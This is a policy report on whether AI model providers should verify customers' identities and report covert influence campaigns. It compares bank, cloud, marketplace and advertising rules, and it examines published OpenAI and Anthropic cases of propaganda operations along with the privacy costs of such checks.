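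The last step is to repeat the check. A bank updates its records and compares them with the customer's payments. A model provider would compare the declared purpose with what the customer asked the model to do, but it may not have kept the logs of those requests. According to *Beyond Training*, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and lets some approved customers exclude their content from the logs or opt out of retention. Google keeps such logs for 90 days, or for 60 days under separate terms for certain advanced models. American banks keep identity records for five years after an account closes.

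OpenAI's ordinary logs would therefore show a reviewer only the last month of a customer's work, even if the customer's declaration was a year old. To check the whole period, the provider would have to compare use with the declaration continuously, or keep a short summary of each account's use after deleting the text. *Beyond Training* identifies a related difficulty. KYC for companies that train models deals with a few large customers running long jobs, but companies that use models send huge numbers of small requests, many of them from software.

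### Identity checks for cloud customers

The most detailed existing draft of such a duty is the rule that the US Commerce Department proposed for cloud companies in January 2024. Under AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), a cloud company would record a foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, telephone number and beneficial owners, and the IP addresses from which the customer used the account. The company would verify the identities before opening the account and keep the records for at least two years after the account closed or the customer last used it.

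The rule is aimed at foreigners, but a cloud company cannot tell who is foreign without asking, so it would have to determine whether every new customer and all of that customer's beneficial owners were American. If they all were, the rest of the rule would not apply. A beneficial owner would be anyone who owned at least 25 percent of the customer or substantially controlled it. The company might therefore have to identify several controlling people for one customer, while a bank has to identify only one.

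The provisions on resellers are the most useful ones to copy. A cloud company would have to ensure that each foreign reseller ran its own identification programme, and give the Department a copy within ten days of a request. If the company knew that a reseller had not fixed its failings, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days. Customers' names would mostly stay with the reseller, but the cloud company's annual filing would describe the reseller's procedures and give figures such as the number of unverified accounts.

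Customers would not have to say what they wanted the service for. The rule also covers only services that let customers run software of their choosing, which probably excludes a finished model that answers requests. The rule mentions disinformation only as one of the capabilities that define which large AI models are of concern. Cloud companies would have to report foreigners who trained such models, but not those who used them to write posts.

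The rule appears never to have become final. According to the preamble reproduced by Justia (2024), it drew on two executive orders. President Trump has since revoked the 2023 order, which dealt with AI. The 2021 order directed the Department to propose identity checks. It rests on a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks, which a notice in the Federal Register (2026) continued in March. The Department therefore still has a basis for the customer checks, though a weaker one for the reports on AI training.

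The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), which represents many of the businesses that would pay for the checks, said KYC was costly, especially for small firms, and ineffective at reducing abuse of cloud services at scale. It wanted the government to encourage good security practice instead. The proposal partly does this, because the Department could exempt cloud companies with good enough programmes for detecting abuse.

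In November 2026 the Department took a different approach to rented computing power when its export-control bureau, BIS (2026), issued a rule meant to stop companies from evading chip restrictions by using data centres in third countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide large amounts of computing to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

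A new rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gives data centre operators good reason to trace their customers' corporate parents. But the rule depends on the parent's country, not on its owners, and it applies only to far more computing power than an influence contractor would need. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS has historically not treated a foreigner's use of software hosted on an American server as an export if the foreigner could not download the software. The new rule narrows that position but still leaves most remote use of software alone.

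### Identity checks for sellers, advertisers and Chinese AI users

Marketplace laws require platforms to identify sellers so that buyers and authorities can find them. Article 30 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online marketplaces to obtain a trader's contact details, a copy of an identity document, payment account details and any trade register number. The trader must also promise to offer only lawful products. The marketplace must make its best efforts to check the information, for instance against free official databases, and must suspend a trader who does not correct errors in it. Small marketplaces are exempt.

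The US INFORM Consumers Act is narrower, covering sellers who make at least 200 sales of new goods, worth at least $5,000 in total, through a marketplace in a year. The marketplace must collect a bank account number, a tax number and contact details, and verify them within ten days. Sellers with at least $20,000 in annual revenue on the marketplace must generally also give buyers their name and address. Neither law requires a marketplace to ask who owns the seller, which makes sense when the main worry is counterfeit or stolen goods.

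The EU regulation on political advertising, which has applied since October 2025, is a much closer model for a know-your-customer duty on persuasion. It defines a sponsor as the person at whose request, or on whose behalf, someone prepares or publishes a political advertisement. Advertising firms must ask their customers whether an advertisement is political, and the published version must name the sponsor and whoever ultimately controls the sponsor. The regulation covers messages meant to influence legislation as well as elections.

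The EU's regulation on political advertising relies on the customer to declare that a message is political advertising, which a covert operator will not do. A model provider could also claim the regulation's exemption for purely ancillary services by arguing that it sells a general writing tool. Google and Meta responded to the regulation by no longer selling political advertising in the EU. Model providers that faced a demanding duty to identify sponsors might similarly ban political customers, including honest ones.

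American law has no general equivalent for online advertisers. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists a bill, the SCAM Act, that would require platforms to verify advertisers' identities, but as of August it had only been introduced. The bill covers fraudulent commercial advertisements, so it would not apply to a campaign of political comments.

China applies an identity duty directly to AI services. Its rules on "deep synthesis", which includes machine-generated text, took effect in January 2023. They require providers to verify users through a mobile number, an identity card number, a company's registration code or the national online identity service, and to stop unverified users from publishing. A draft of China's later rules on generative AI repeated the real-name requirement, but the final version instead requires an agreement with each registered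 user and leaves identity checks to the older laws. This is the broadest existing duty, but it only requires providers to identify the account holder.

### What AI companies check now

Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* originally described a check, using a document and a selfie, only for individuals. It now also covers businesses, which give their legal name, address and registration number along with one person's identity document. An outside company, Persona, carries out the checks and holds the images. Businesses do not have to name their owners or clients.

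It is less clear who has to verify their identity. A spokesperson cited by SC Media said the July policy on flagged accounts was meant to give a small group of users a way to appeal. Anthropic's help page allows for broader use, including checks before a customer can use "certain capabilities" and routine platform integrity checks. Huxiu's *OpenAI与Anthropic要求用户验证身份，AI匿名时代终结* (2026), an article in the Chinese business press, predicts that customers who give complex tasks to AI agents will probably have to verify their identity, but Anthropic's page does not mention agents. PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks, Anthropic Says* (2026) links the change to industry-wide pressure over fraud, underage use and other violations.

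OpenAI introduced an identity check for organisations in April 2025. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025), an organisation that passes gets access to advanced models and additional features. The check requires a government identity document from a supported country, and each document can verify only one organisation every 90 days. OpenAI tells applicants to check that their details match official records.

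The 90-day limit makes it harder to register accounts in bulk for resale, though one willing person could still verify about four organisations a year. Despite its name, the check only connects an organisation to a real person, who may be a junior employee or someone paid to help. A bank would at least have to identify somebody who runs the company.

Individual ChatGPT users face lighter checks. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* says the company occasionally asks users for identity documents to confirm they are eligible for its services. Most of the newer checks concern age, and McConvey's *California child-safety laws expand age checks to addictive feeds, AI chatbots* (2026) reports that California is extending age checks to AI chatbots. An age check can be designed to withhold the user's name. Huxiu reports that when OpenAI's software mistakes an adult for a minor,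 the user has to present a document and a live selfie, but OpenAI learns only that the user is an adult.

AI companies have asked about purpose most thoroughly in cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders use the same skills. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos, a model unusually good at hacking, only to selected organisations that would use it to secure their software. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives verified users more freedom to do security work with its models. Google, which also sells access to Anthropic's models, requires customers to complete a separate consent procedure before using Mythos and certain others, according to *Beyond Training*.

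These programmes suit cybersecurity because defenders are fairly easy to recognise. A security team has an employer and a network to protect, and can usually show that it has permission to test a system. Persuasion has no comparable group of approved users. A provider that admitted only established political parties, advertising agencies and charities would exclude a residents' group fighting a motorway, but would probably admit a contractor with a respectable website.

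### Five owners, a reseller and an unnamed client

Suppose five people each own 20 percent of a communications firm. A mining company secretly pays the firm to invent local residents who will argue online against a new mining tax. The firm buys model access from a foreign reseller, which has a single account with an American model provider. The table treats each rule as if it covered the sale of model access, although most do not.

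| Rule | What it would reveal | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| US bank rules | The firm's name and one person who runs it | All five owners as owners; the mining company |
| FATF standard | The firm's name, and anyone who controls it through voting agreements or other means, or else its senior manager | The mining company, unless the purchase counts as made on its owners' behalf |
| Proposed US cloud rule | To the reseller: the firm's name, payment details and anyone with substantial control | Owners without substantial control; the purpose; the mining company |
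| EU and US marketplace rules | The reseller, as the seller | The firm, its owners and the mining company |
| Chinese real-name rules | The account holder, whether firm or employee | The owners and the mining company |
| EU political advertising rules | The mining company and whoever controls it, if the firm answers truthfully | The mining company, if the firm says nothing or lies |
| Current Anthropic or OpenAI checks on organisations | The reseller and one person connected with it | The firm, its owners and the mining company |

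A lower ownership threshold would solve part of the problem. At 20 percent, all five owners would count. The firm could add a sixth equal partner to bring each share below 17 percent, but a 15 percent threshold would still include all six. The EU's new anti-money-laundering regulation, which applies from July 2027, keeps 25 percent as the normal threshold and allows a lower one for riskier types of company. No threshold would reveal the mining company, because it owns no part of the firm.

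The reseller is a bigger obstacle than the threshold. With only its current checks, the model provider would not know that the firm existed. If the reseller had to identify its customers and answer the provider's questions about them, as in the proposed cloud rule, the provider could get the firm's name. It would get the mining company's name only if the reseller also had to ask whom the firm was working for and the firm told the truth.

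The firm's bank is better placed to identify the sponsor because it can see the mining company's payment. But companies routinely pay communications firms, so the bank has no reason to be suspicious. Neither the bank nor the model provider has much to report unless someone combines the bank's information about who paid with the provider's information about what the money bought.

A truthful answer can also mislead, because the client the firm names might itself be a front. The research centre in a Russian operation exposed in 2026 was one such front, and its local staff apparently did not know whom they were working for.

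### Checking everyone, some customers or some purposes

With a universal check, the provider does not have to guess who will cause trouble, but it does have to check a very large number of people. OpenAI's chief executive put the number of people using its systems at around 800 million in April 2025, as Biometric Update reported, and very few of them run influence operations. The provider would collect identity documents from hundreds of millions of people, with risks to their privacy, and still learn nothing about its resellers' customers.

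Checking only larger customers could miss influence operations, which do not need to be big, though it would be cheaper and providers already sort customers by size. *Beyond Training* describes how OpenAI moves API customers through paid tiers after they have spent between $5 and $1,000, and how Anthropic raises the number of requests a customer can send as it moves up. A hundred fake personas that each post ten comments a day would need about 1,000 requests a day. Anthropic's lowest tier allows 50 requests a minute, or 72,000 a day, so the operation would use less than 2 percent of its allowance. The INFORM Consumers Act, by contrast, can use sales volume as a trigger because a dealer in stolen goods has to sell a lot of them to make much money.

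A purpose-triggered check would be narrower still. The provider would ask for documents only when a customer declared a persuasion campaign or used the model in a way that suggested one. Almost all customers would avoid the check, but it would usually come after the campaign had started. A contractor asked for its clients' names could abandon the account and open another one elsewhere, while honest campaigners would stay and provide the documents.

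The service-based and purpose-triggered checks work best together. Before getting bulk access or fine-tuning, a business would give its registered name and number, name a responsible person, and say whom it is working for. The provider would verify the registration and the person but take the business's word about its client. It would ask for a full list of owners and evidence of the client's identity only after a warning sign. Resellers would collect the same information from customers who wanted the same services. Ordinary chatbot subscribers would give more information only if their use of the model raised suspicion.

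Model providers will probably ask for an exemption like the one in the proposed cloud rule, arguing that good monitoring makes identity checks unnecessary. Monitoring caught the 2025 influence-for-hire operation, but a provider that relies on it alone may not know whose account it closed. The light identity check is useful because the provider does it before the customer has any reason to disappear.

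## Detecting a campaign and reporting it

An identity check gives a provider a customer's name and declared purpose. This information is of little use until the provider notices that the account is being used for something else and tells someone who can act on it. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic described fourteen cases of covert influence work among their own customers, which makes it possible to examine how each was detected and whether a verified name would have helped. However, the companies chose which cases to publish, and nobody knows how many operations they missed.

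### What the provider can and cannot see

Social media platforms usually first see an operation once its posts are circulating. A model provider may see it earlier, while the operators are still choosing targets and drafting material. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says the company can no longer see an operation once it goes live.

Prompts are the most obvious evidence, because operators often tell the model what they are trying to do. One operator in Bangladesh used a program called "fake_news_3.py" to ask Claude for 15 headlines, three detailed stories and 15 image descriptions at a time. The language of the prompts can also be revealing, as when someone posing as an American gives instructions in Chinese. Separate accounts may reuse the same instructions almost word for word. Customers also upload work documents, such as plans and staff assessments, which can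 reveal more than the propaganda does.

A provider can also compare a published post with its own records, as long as it still has them. Anthropic exactly matched a post by the Russian state outlet Sputnik Africa to Claude's output. Platforms lack these records and have to guess whether a machine wrote a post. Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* quotes Naushad UzZaman of the security firm Blackbird.AI as saying that reliable tools for detecting machine-written text do not exist and that existing ones raise many false alarms.

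A provider does not see where customers publish the text, who pays them, or who reads it. To find out, its investigators have to search the public internet or rely on tips. Operators sometimes supply audience figures, but these are hard to trust. A Turkish company that used Claude to build dashboards for fake accounts recorded millions of views for one Malaysian official, and Anthropic could not verify the number.

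Many requests from campaign operators are ordinary. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or building a website, that could be innocent or abusive depending on the context.

### Measuring reach with the Breakout Scale

Both companies rate operations on the six-category Breakout Scale, which the investigator Ben Nimmo published at the Brookings Institution in 2020, before he joined OpenAI.

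| Category | What investigators have to find |
|---|---|
| One | Activity in one community on one platform |
| Two | Activity on several platforms without spread to real audiences, or on one platform with it |
| Three | Activity on several platforms, with spread to real audiences |
| Four | Pick-up by other media, such as newspapers or radio |
| Five | Amplification by celebrities or other prominent people |
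| Six | A change in policy or other concrete action, or a call for violence |

The scale measures how far material spreads, not whether anyone believes it. *Production, Persuasion, and Power* (DiResta, 2026) treats the effect of such campaigns on public opinion as an open question. Even reach can be hard to judge. In one earlier case, OpenAI found an account with 17,000 followers that looked as if someone had taken it over and renamed it, so the followers may never have chosen to read the operation's posts.

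Investigators also apply the categories inconsistently. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because matching videos appeared on several platforms, though it found no evidence of a wider audience. It put an Iranian opposition group in Category Two, even though the group had its own television and radio outlets. The ratings can separate a failed campaign from one that reached the newspapers, but a law should not make a penalty depend on the difference between Categories Two and Three.

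### What gave OpenAI's cases away

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (June 2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts that probably originated in China. The first group wrote comments and edited images for accounts that posed as Americans and complained that data centres were raising household electricity bills. The operators wrote their prompts in Simplified Chinese and connected through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. They also asked ChatGPT to polish work reports about building believable accounts and avoiding detection by Facebook. OpenAI concluded that they probably worked for a private technology company with provincial governments as clients.

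The second group produced cartoons and short comments attacking American tariffs and technology policy. Its users wrote about protests, petitioners and crowd movements in terms that suggested a connection to the Chinese police. One user called the accounts a "water army", a common Chinese term for coordinated commenters. OpenAI rated this group's campaign Category One and found no evidence that the first group's campaign had spread beyond its own accounts.

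OpenAI doesn't offer its models in China, so a document check would have forced both groups to find foreign identity documents or someone willing to let them use theirs. That is an obstacle for people who need many accounts, but the check would not have revealed the provincial governments.

The August case began with social media posts and led to the International Burke Institute, which called itself an expert community based in Israel and published a "sovereignty index" flattering to Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes operators who wrote prompts in Russian, told ChatGPT to hide any linguistic sign of it, and used the model mainly to promote the institute. ChatGPT had not written the articles on the institute's website. OpenAI checked 36 of them and found that 34 were copies of work published elsewhere, some under the wrong author's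 name.

Most of the posts got few views, but the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI rated the operation at the low end of Category Three. A document check would again have hindered the operators in Russia. But some real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences, and OpenAI could not determine their connection to the operators. If one of them had opened the account, the passport and address would have been genuine.

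### The Russian research centre and the Iranian journalists

In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* described a Russian group, which OpenAI named Dark Clark, that hardly used ChatGPT for propaganda and mainly used it to write progress reports for an unidentified superior. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), in most cases OpenAI did not see the operators create campaign content with its models. The exceptions included fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026).

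Many of the progress reports concerned the Social Research Center, which presented itself as a platform for research on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. The operators ran it through an invented woman called Mia Clark, in whose name they hired, paid and directed researchers, according to Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network*. The centre published more than 60 articles, many containing original research. OpenAI believes that the researchers worked in good faith and did not know their employer was Russian.

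CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026) reports that OpenAI concluded the Russians probably controlled the centre because the progress reports discussed pay scales and whom to hire or fire. A filter for persuasive writing would not have flagged these reports. The model's score on a persuasion test would also have been irrelevant, because writing them doesn't require a persuasive model.

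OpenAI rated the operation Category Five, the first it had disrupted at that level. The operators reported impersonating an education authority in Lima and getting schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. Stories about the events appeared in Peru and Poland. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament then suggested barring Bandera's supporters from entering the country.

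According to NPR, the operators sometimes claimed credit for events they had not caused, so their progress reports are weak evidence without outside confirmation. The rating covers the whole operation, including the emails, the hired staff and the journalists who were fooled, so it gives little indication of how much ChatGPT contributed.

An identity check would have inconvenienced the operators, who were connecting from Russia through VPNs, but any of their honest employees in Latin America could have opened an account with a genuine passport and truthfully given research as the purpose. OpenAI's current check on organisations accepts any real person connected with them, so it would probably have let the centre through. A check on whoever controlled the centre would have been harder to pass, because Mia Clark had no passport. The operators could have paid a local manager to act as director,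 but OpenAI would then at least have had someone to question.

The Iranian group in the same report also used VPNs and wrote its prompts in Persian. It used ChatGPT to improve long articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran and to write pitches to editors under seven invented names. About a dozen outlets, including one with nearly two million Facebook followers, published almost 100 articles between July 2025 and October 2026. OpenAI rated the articles Category Four and the group's social media comments, which few people noticed, Category Two.

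Freelance journalists routinely polish articles and pitch them to editors, but they rarely use seven names. If OpenAI had held a verified name for each account, a reviewer could have compared it with the bylines. That comparison would also flag writers who use pseudonyms for good reasons, and it would not identify the client, if there was one. OpenAI thought the group looked like a commercial contractor but could not say which one.

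### Anthropic's nine cases

Anthropic's September report covers a wider range of customers, including registered companies, state employees and a lone operator with a script. The last column of the table is a judgement about what a document check would have added.

| Operation | How Anthropic found it | Main uses of Claude | Breakout category | What an identity check would have added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
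| Russian-run radio operation in the Central African Republic | Tip from the research group All Eyes on Wagner | Scripts, employment contracts, staff scoring, forged documents | Four | A name that specialists might have recognised |
| French advertising agency with about 70 fake news sites | Own investigation; near-identical articles appeared within three minutes | Slanted rewrites of real news | Two | The agency's name, but not its clients' |
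| Turkish technology company working on Malaysian politics | Own detection systems | Voter targeting, control of fake accounts, false dossiers | Two | The company's name, but not its clients' |
| Four people producing material for Russian state media | Own detection systems | Articles, captions and broadcast scripts | Not rated | Possibly a link to the employer |
| Three Iranian propaganda institutions | Own investigation; users named their institutions | Campaign plans, manuals, personas | Three | A barrier, since Anthropic blocks access from Iran |
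| Pro-Awami League fake news in Bangladesh | Own investigation | Batches of invented stories | Three | One person behind 29 accounts |
| Network aligned with the Iranian opposition group MEK | Own investigation | Impersonating an activist, profiling people in Iran | Two | Names of people who worked for the group's media |
| Political posts in Kenya | Tip from OpenAI | Batches of 50 posts | One | The operator's name, which Anthropic never learned |
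| Campaign linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Own investigation | Reports by a fake charity, testimony for the UN, files on politicians | Three | The name of the person using the account |

Anthropic found seven of the nine operations itself, although no law required it to look, so in those cases a KYC law would mainly have added the customers' names.

A verified name would have been most useful against people who keep coming back, because a company that knows only an email address cannot keep them out for long. The Bangladeshi operator moved among 29 accounts, and one document per person would have made that much harder. Anthropic expects the operator to try again. The Kenyan case started when OpenAI told Anthropic about someone who had returned to OpenAI's service after a ban. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes another returning customer, apparently a Russian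 marketing company, which also used other firms' tools to make videos.

As registered businesses, the French agency and the Turkish company could have passed a business check with their real papers. Both did ordinary commercial work or claimed to. Anthropic named the French agency but never established who had commissioned its articles.

A customer's name also helps detect a campaign only if the person reading it knows why it matters. Lautman reports that All Eyes on Wagner found subscription invoices for ChatGPT and Claude tied to a man who coordinated work in the Central African Republic for Politology, a Russian influence network. The providers may therefore have had his name, or someone else's, in their billing records all along, but it took researchers who had followed the network for years to recognize its significance.

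Finally, the account holder may be a victim. In one hacking case in the same Anthropic report, criminals stole a company's key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks. A perfect identity check would have led investigators to the company rather than the criminals.

### Why most alarms are false

Published cases give a misleading impression of detection because they leave out the accounts that looked suspicious but turned out to be harmless. A hypothetical example shows how many such accounts there could be.

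Suppose that a provider has 100 million accounts and that covert operators run 1,000 of them. Its system flags 90 percent of the operators' accounts and wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of the others. It therefore catches 900 operator accounts, along with 0.1 percent of 99,999,000 innocent ones, which is 99,999. The share of flagged accounts that belong to operators is

900 ÷ (900 + 99,999) ≈ 0.9 percent.

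More than 99 percent of the flagged accounts belong to innocent customers, even though the system wrongly flags only 0.1 percent of innocent customers. This is the base-rate problem, in which almost nobody is guilty, so even a small error rate produces far more false alarms than correct ones.

A second test helps a great deal if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose a human reviewer recognises 90 percent of operators and wrongly suspects 1 percent of innocent customers. Identity data could provide another test. Suppose half of the operators, but only 2 percent of innocent customers, have identity documents that do not match how they use the account (these rates are also invented).

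| Tests applied | Operator accounts left | Innocent accounts left | Share belonging to operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 99,999,000 | 0.001% |
| First test | 900 | 99,999 | 0.9% |
| First test and identity data | 450 | about 2,000 | 18% |
| First test and human review | 810 | about 1,000 | 45% |
| All three | 405 | about 20 | 95% |

In the last row, the provider misses nearly 600 of the 1,000 operator accounts, even though the result looks impressive. It would do better to use identity data to decide which accounts to review first than to skip everyone whose documents are in order, since that group includes the French agency and the Social Research Center's employees.

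The calculation also assumes that the tests fail independently, which they may not. If the reviewer reads the same prompts that triggered the first flag, an innocent campaign consultant may look just as suspicious the second time. If the reviewer wrongly suspected 20 percent of the innocent flagged accounts rather than 1 percent, operators would make up only about 4 percent of the accounts still under suspicion. Identity data helps here because it comes from outside the conversation.

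Verified names can also show that several accounts belong to the same customer. One flagged account among 100 million is weak evidence of a campaign, but ten flagged accounts under one name are worth investigating, even if the name itself raises no suspicion. An advertising agency's ten accounts could still all be flagged by mistake because they are used in similar ways, so someone would have to check what the agency does.

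Monitoring can still work, because a large provider can afford to review every flagged account. At half an hour each, the 100,899 accounts would take about 50,000 hours, or a year's work for nearly 30 people. Sending the list to the government before that review would be dangerous, because 99,999 innocent people would be on it.

### How banks report suspicion

An American bank must file a suspicious activity report when it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that a transaction of at least $5,000 involves the proceeds of crime, is meant to evade the reporting rules, or has no apparent lawful purpose. It normally has 30 days to file after detecting the relevant facts, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. It should also call the authorities immediately about urgent matters such as terrorist financing.

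The report is secret. A bank may not tell the customer about it, since a launderer who knew would move the money. In return, the law protects the bank from civil claims by the customer over the report. Without that protection, a bank might face a lawsuit for reporting an innocent person or a fine for staying silent.

Some of this would transfer easily to model providers. They would need the same protection from lawsuits, and a 30-day deadline would be reasonable for a slow campaign, provided they preserved the relevant logs as soon as they became suspicious. But the trigger for a report would have to be reason to believe that a campaign combined fake personas with a hidden sponsor, rather than suspicion of a crime.

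The secrecy rule for banks is harder to apply to model providers. Providers ban the accounts they find running campaigns, which alerts the operators, and then publish what they learned. Imposing the same rule on them would end reports like the ones above. A better rule would stop a provider from warning the customer during an investigation but let it publish afterwards.

### Heavy penalties and weak reports

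FinCEN received about 4.7 million reports from banks in fiscal year 2024, or nearly 13,000 a day. No agency can investigate that many. Police and prosecutors mostly search them as a database when they already have a name.

The economist Előd Takáts offered an explanation for the volume of reports in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011). In his model, a bank judges how suspicious each transaction is, and the government uses the bank's reports to decide what to investigate. The government fines the bank for failing to report a transaction that turns out to be laundering, but a pointless report costs the bank very little. As the fine rises, the bank reports less and less suspicious transactions. At the extreme, it reports everything, and the government learns no more than if the bank had reported nothing, because the reports no longer show which customers the bank thinks deserve attention.

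Takáts found American experience consistent with this. Fines and bank reports rose, especially after the Patriot Act of 2001, while prosecutions for money laundering fell. This evidence is only suggestive, since prosecutors may have turned to terrorism in those years. He proposed lower fines and a fee for each report, so that banks would file only those they thought worth the fee.

The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, surveyed 19 of them and found that they had filed more than 640,000 reports in 2017. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on about 4 percent of its reports. The banks have an interest in making the system look wasteful, and 4 percent probably understates how often the reports are used, because an investigator can read one without contacting the bank. Still, Takáts's model would predict that most reports lead to no visible inquiry.

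Model providers would face the same incentives with worse information. In the invented example, a provider that feared a large fine for every missed operator would have good reason to file all 100,899 reports rather than pay reviewers to narrow them down. The agency would then have to find the 900 useful ones. A filing fee might discourage such over-reporting, as might requiring a human reviewer to explain in each report what the customer did and why it seemed deceptive.

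### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. OpenAI then disclosed that it had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025, after its automated tools and human investigators flagged the account for possible misuse of the model to further violence. According to the Wall Street Journal, about a dozen employees discussed the account, and some wanted to alert the police. OpenAI decided that the conversations did not meet its standard for alerting them, an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others. It contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police only after the attack.

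Canada's minister for AI, Evan Solomon, summoned OpenAI's representatives to Ottawa, and ministers warned that they would legislate if the company did not change its practices. OpenAI adopted more flexible criteria for contacting the police and said it would have reported the account under them. It promised the police a direct point of contact. It also discovered that the attacker had opened a second account after the ban.

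Police had already visited the attacker's home several times over mental health concerns, so nobody can say whether a report from OpenAI would have prevented the killings. But the second account is a strong argument for identity checks, because OpenAI unknowingly went on serving a person it had judged too dangerous to serve.

The case also shows why providers feel pressure to over-report. The whole country heard that OpenAI had not made a report. If the company had reported hundreds of teenagers who wrote violent fiction, no minister would have spoken up for most of them. Any provider that saw this would lower its threshold for reporting, whatever the law required.

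Reporting a persuasion campaign should require stronger evidence than reporting a threat to life. A threat to life justifies a quick report on uncertain evidence, because waiting could be fatal and the police are clearly the right people to call. A network of fake commenters rarely requires action within the hour, and the police may be the wrong people to tell.

### Who should receive a report about political speech

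By analogy with banking, a state agency is the obvious choice to receive these reports. It can compel banks to disclose who paid a contractor, which providers and platforms cannot do, and it can compare the answer with intelligence from abroad. France already has an agency, VIGINUM, that investigates foreign digital interference. In the United States, by contrast, the Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February 2025, and the State Department closed its office for countering foreign disinformation that April.

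The bigger difficulty is that the government may be the customer. The Turkish company in Anthropic's report received a request for a million artificial views in support of Malaysia's sitting prime minister. It also sought a contract with the national communications regulator, apparently without success. Malaysian lawmakers might choose an agency like that to receive reports. The Kenyan posts praised a serving cabinet secretary, and Anthropic linked another operation to officials in the Emirates. Even an agency with no part in a campaign would acquire a list of people who write about politics, so any reporting rule has to answer objections about surveillance.

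Providers could report covert campaigns to an independent body instead of directly to the state. American law already requires online services to report child sexual abuse material to a private non-profit, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which passes the reports to the police. It received more than 20 million reports in 2024. A similar body for covert campaigns could check a provider's evidence, remove the names of people who had done nothing wrong, and refer a case to the authorities only if it found signs of an offence or of direction by a foreign state.

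That centre's task is easier, because the material is illegal whoever sends it. A body that judged political campaigns would make enemies whenever it reached a conclusion. The Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied false claims about American elections, lost most of its staff in 2024 after lawsuits and congressional subpoenas. An independent body would need secure funding and legal protection at least as strong as banks have.

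Platforms are the most practical recipients for technical details such as account names and web addresses, because they can remove fake accounts within hours. They can also supply leads to AI providers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes an investigation that began with a lead from WhatsApp. But telling X and Facebook would have done little about Dark Clark, which worked through schools, journalists and its own research staff, or about the Iranian group's articles, which appeared in online magazines. According to NPR, the Middle East Monitor has since removed the author pages, while one persona's posts were still on the community section of Daily Kos, an American news site. A duty to share information should therefore include the editors and institutions that an operation has deceived.

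Publication reaches all of these people at once, lets outsiders check the evidence, and gives the accused a chance to reply. The Burke Institute issued an angry statement disputing the press coverage. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* points out that no named person signed the statement and that it did not address UNICEF's denial of being a partner. The institute's website stayed online. Publication can embarrass an operation without stopping it, and the next operator may learn from a detailed report what to avoid.

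A provider may also have a stake in what it reports. A company that decides for itself which covert campaigns to expose has less reason to look for those that praise its products. OpenAI's June report concerned campaigns against data centres and against OpenAI itself, and it described American AI infrastructure as a foundation of economic growth. The evidence of deception may still be sound, and the report acknowledged that the debate over data centres was legitimate.

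The best arrangement would give each recipient the information it can act on. Threats to life would go to the police at once. Account names and web addresses would go to platforms and the organisations an operation had deceived. The customer's identity and whatever the provider knew about the client would go to the independent body, which could pass a case to the state or withhold it if the state appeared to be the sponsor. The provider would publish an account of the operation after the investigation, and the independent body could publish its own.

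## Limiting the cost to privacy and anonymous speech

A provider must collect customers' names before it can report any, and most of the customers it identifies will never run a covert campaign. Identity checks burden legitimate users in four ways: their identity documents can leak, their conversations become linked to their names, some of them will say less, and those without documents lose access. These problems need separate remedies. For example, deleting passport scans quickly reduces the risk of a leak but doesn't help people who have no passport.

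### Leaks, linked conversations, silence and exclusion

Leaks are the easiest privacy harm to document. In October 2025 the chat platform Discord disclosed that hackers had broken into a customer service contractor and might have obtained photographs of about 70,000 users' identity documents, which the users had submitted to appeal decisions about their age. Discord still announced wider age checks the following February, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, noted in a letter to a Senate committee (EFF, 2026). In July 2025 Tea, an app on which women warn each other about men, exposed about 13,000 selfies and identity photographs that users had submitted for verification. Tea said it had kept the data to meet law enforcement requirements about cyberbullying, which is roughly the reason lawmakers would give for making providers keep documents under a KYC law.

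From 2007, South Korea required large websites to verify the identity of people who posted on them. In 2011, hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million users of two services run by SK Communications. The Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the law in 2012, partly because it had not noticeably reduced illegal posts and had pushed users towards foreign sites.

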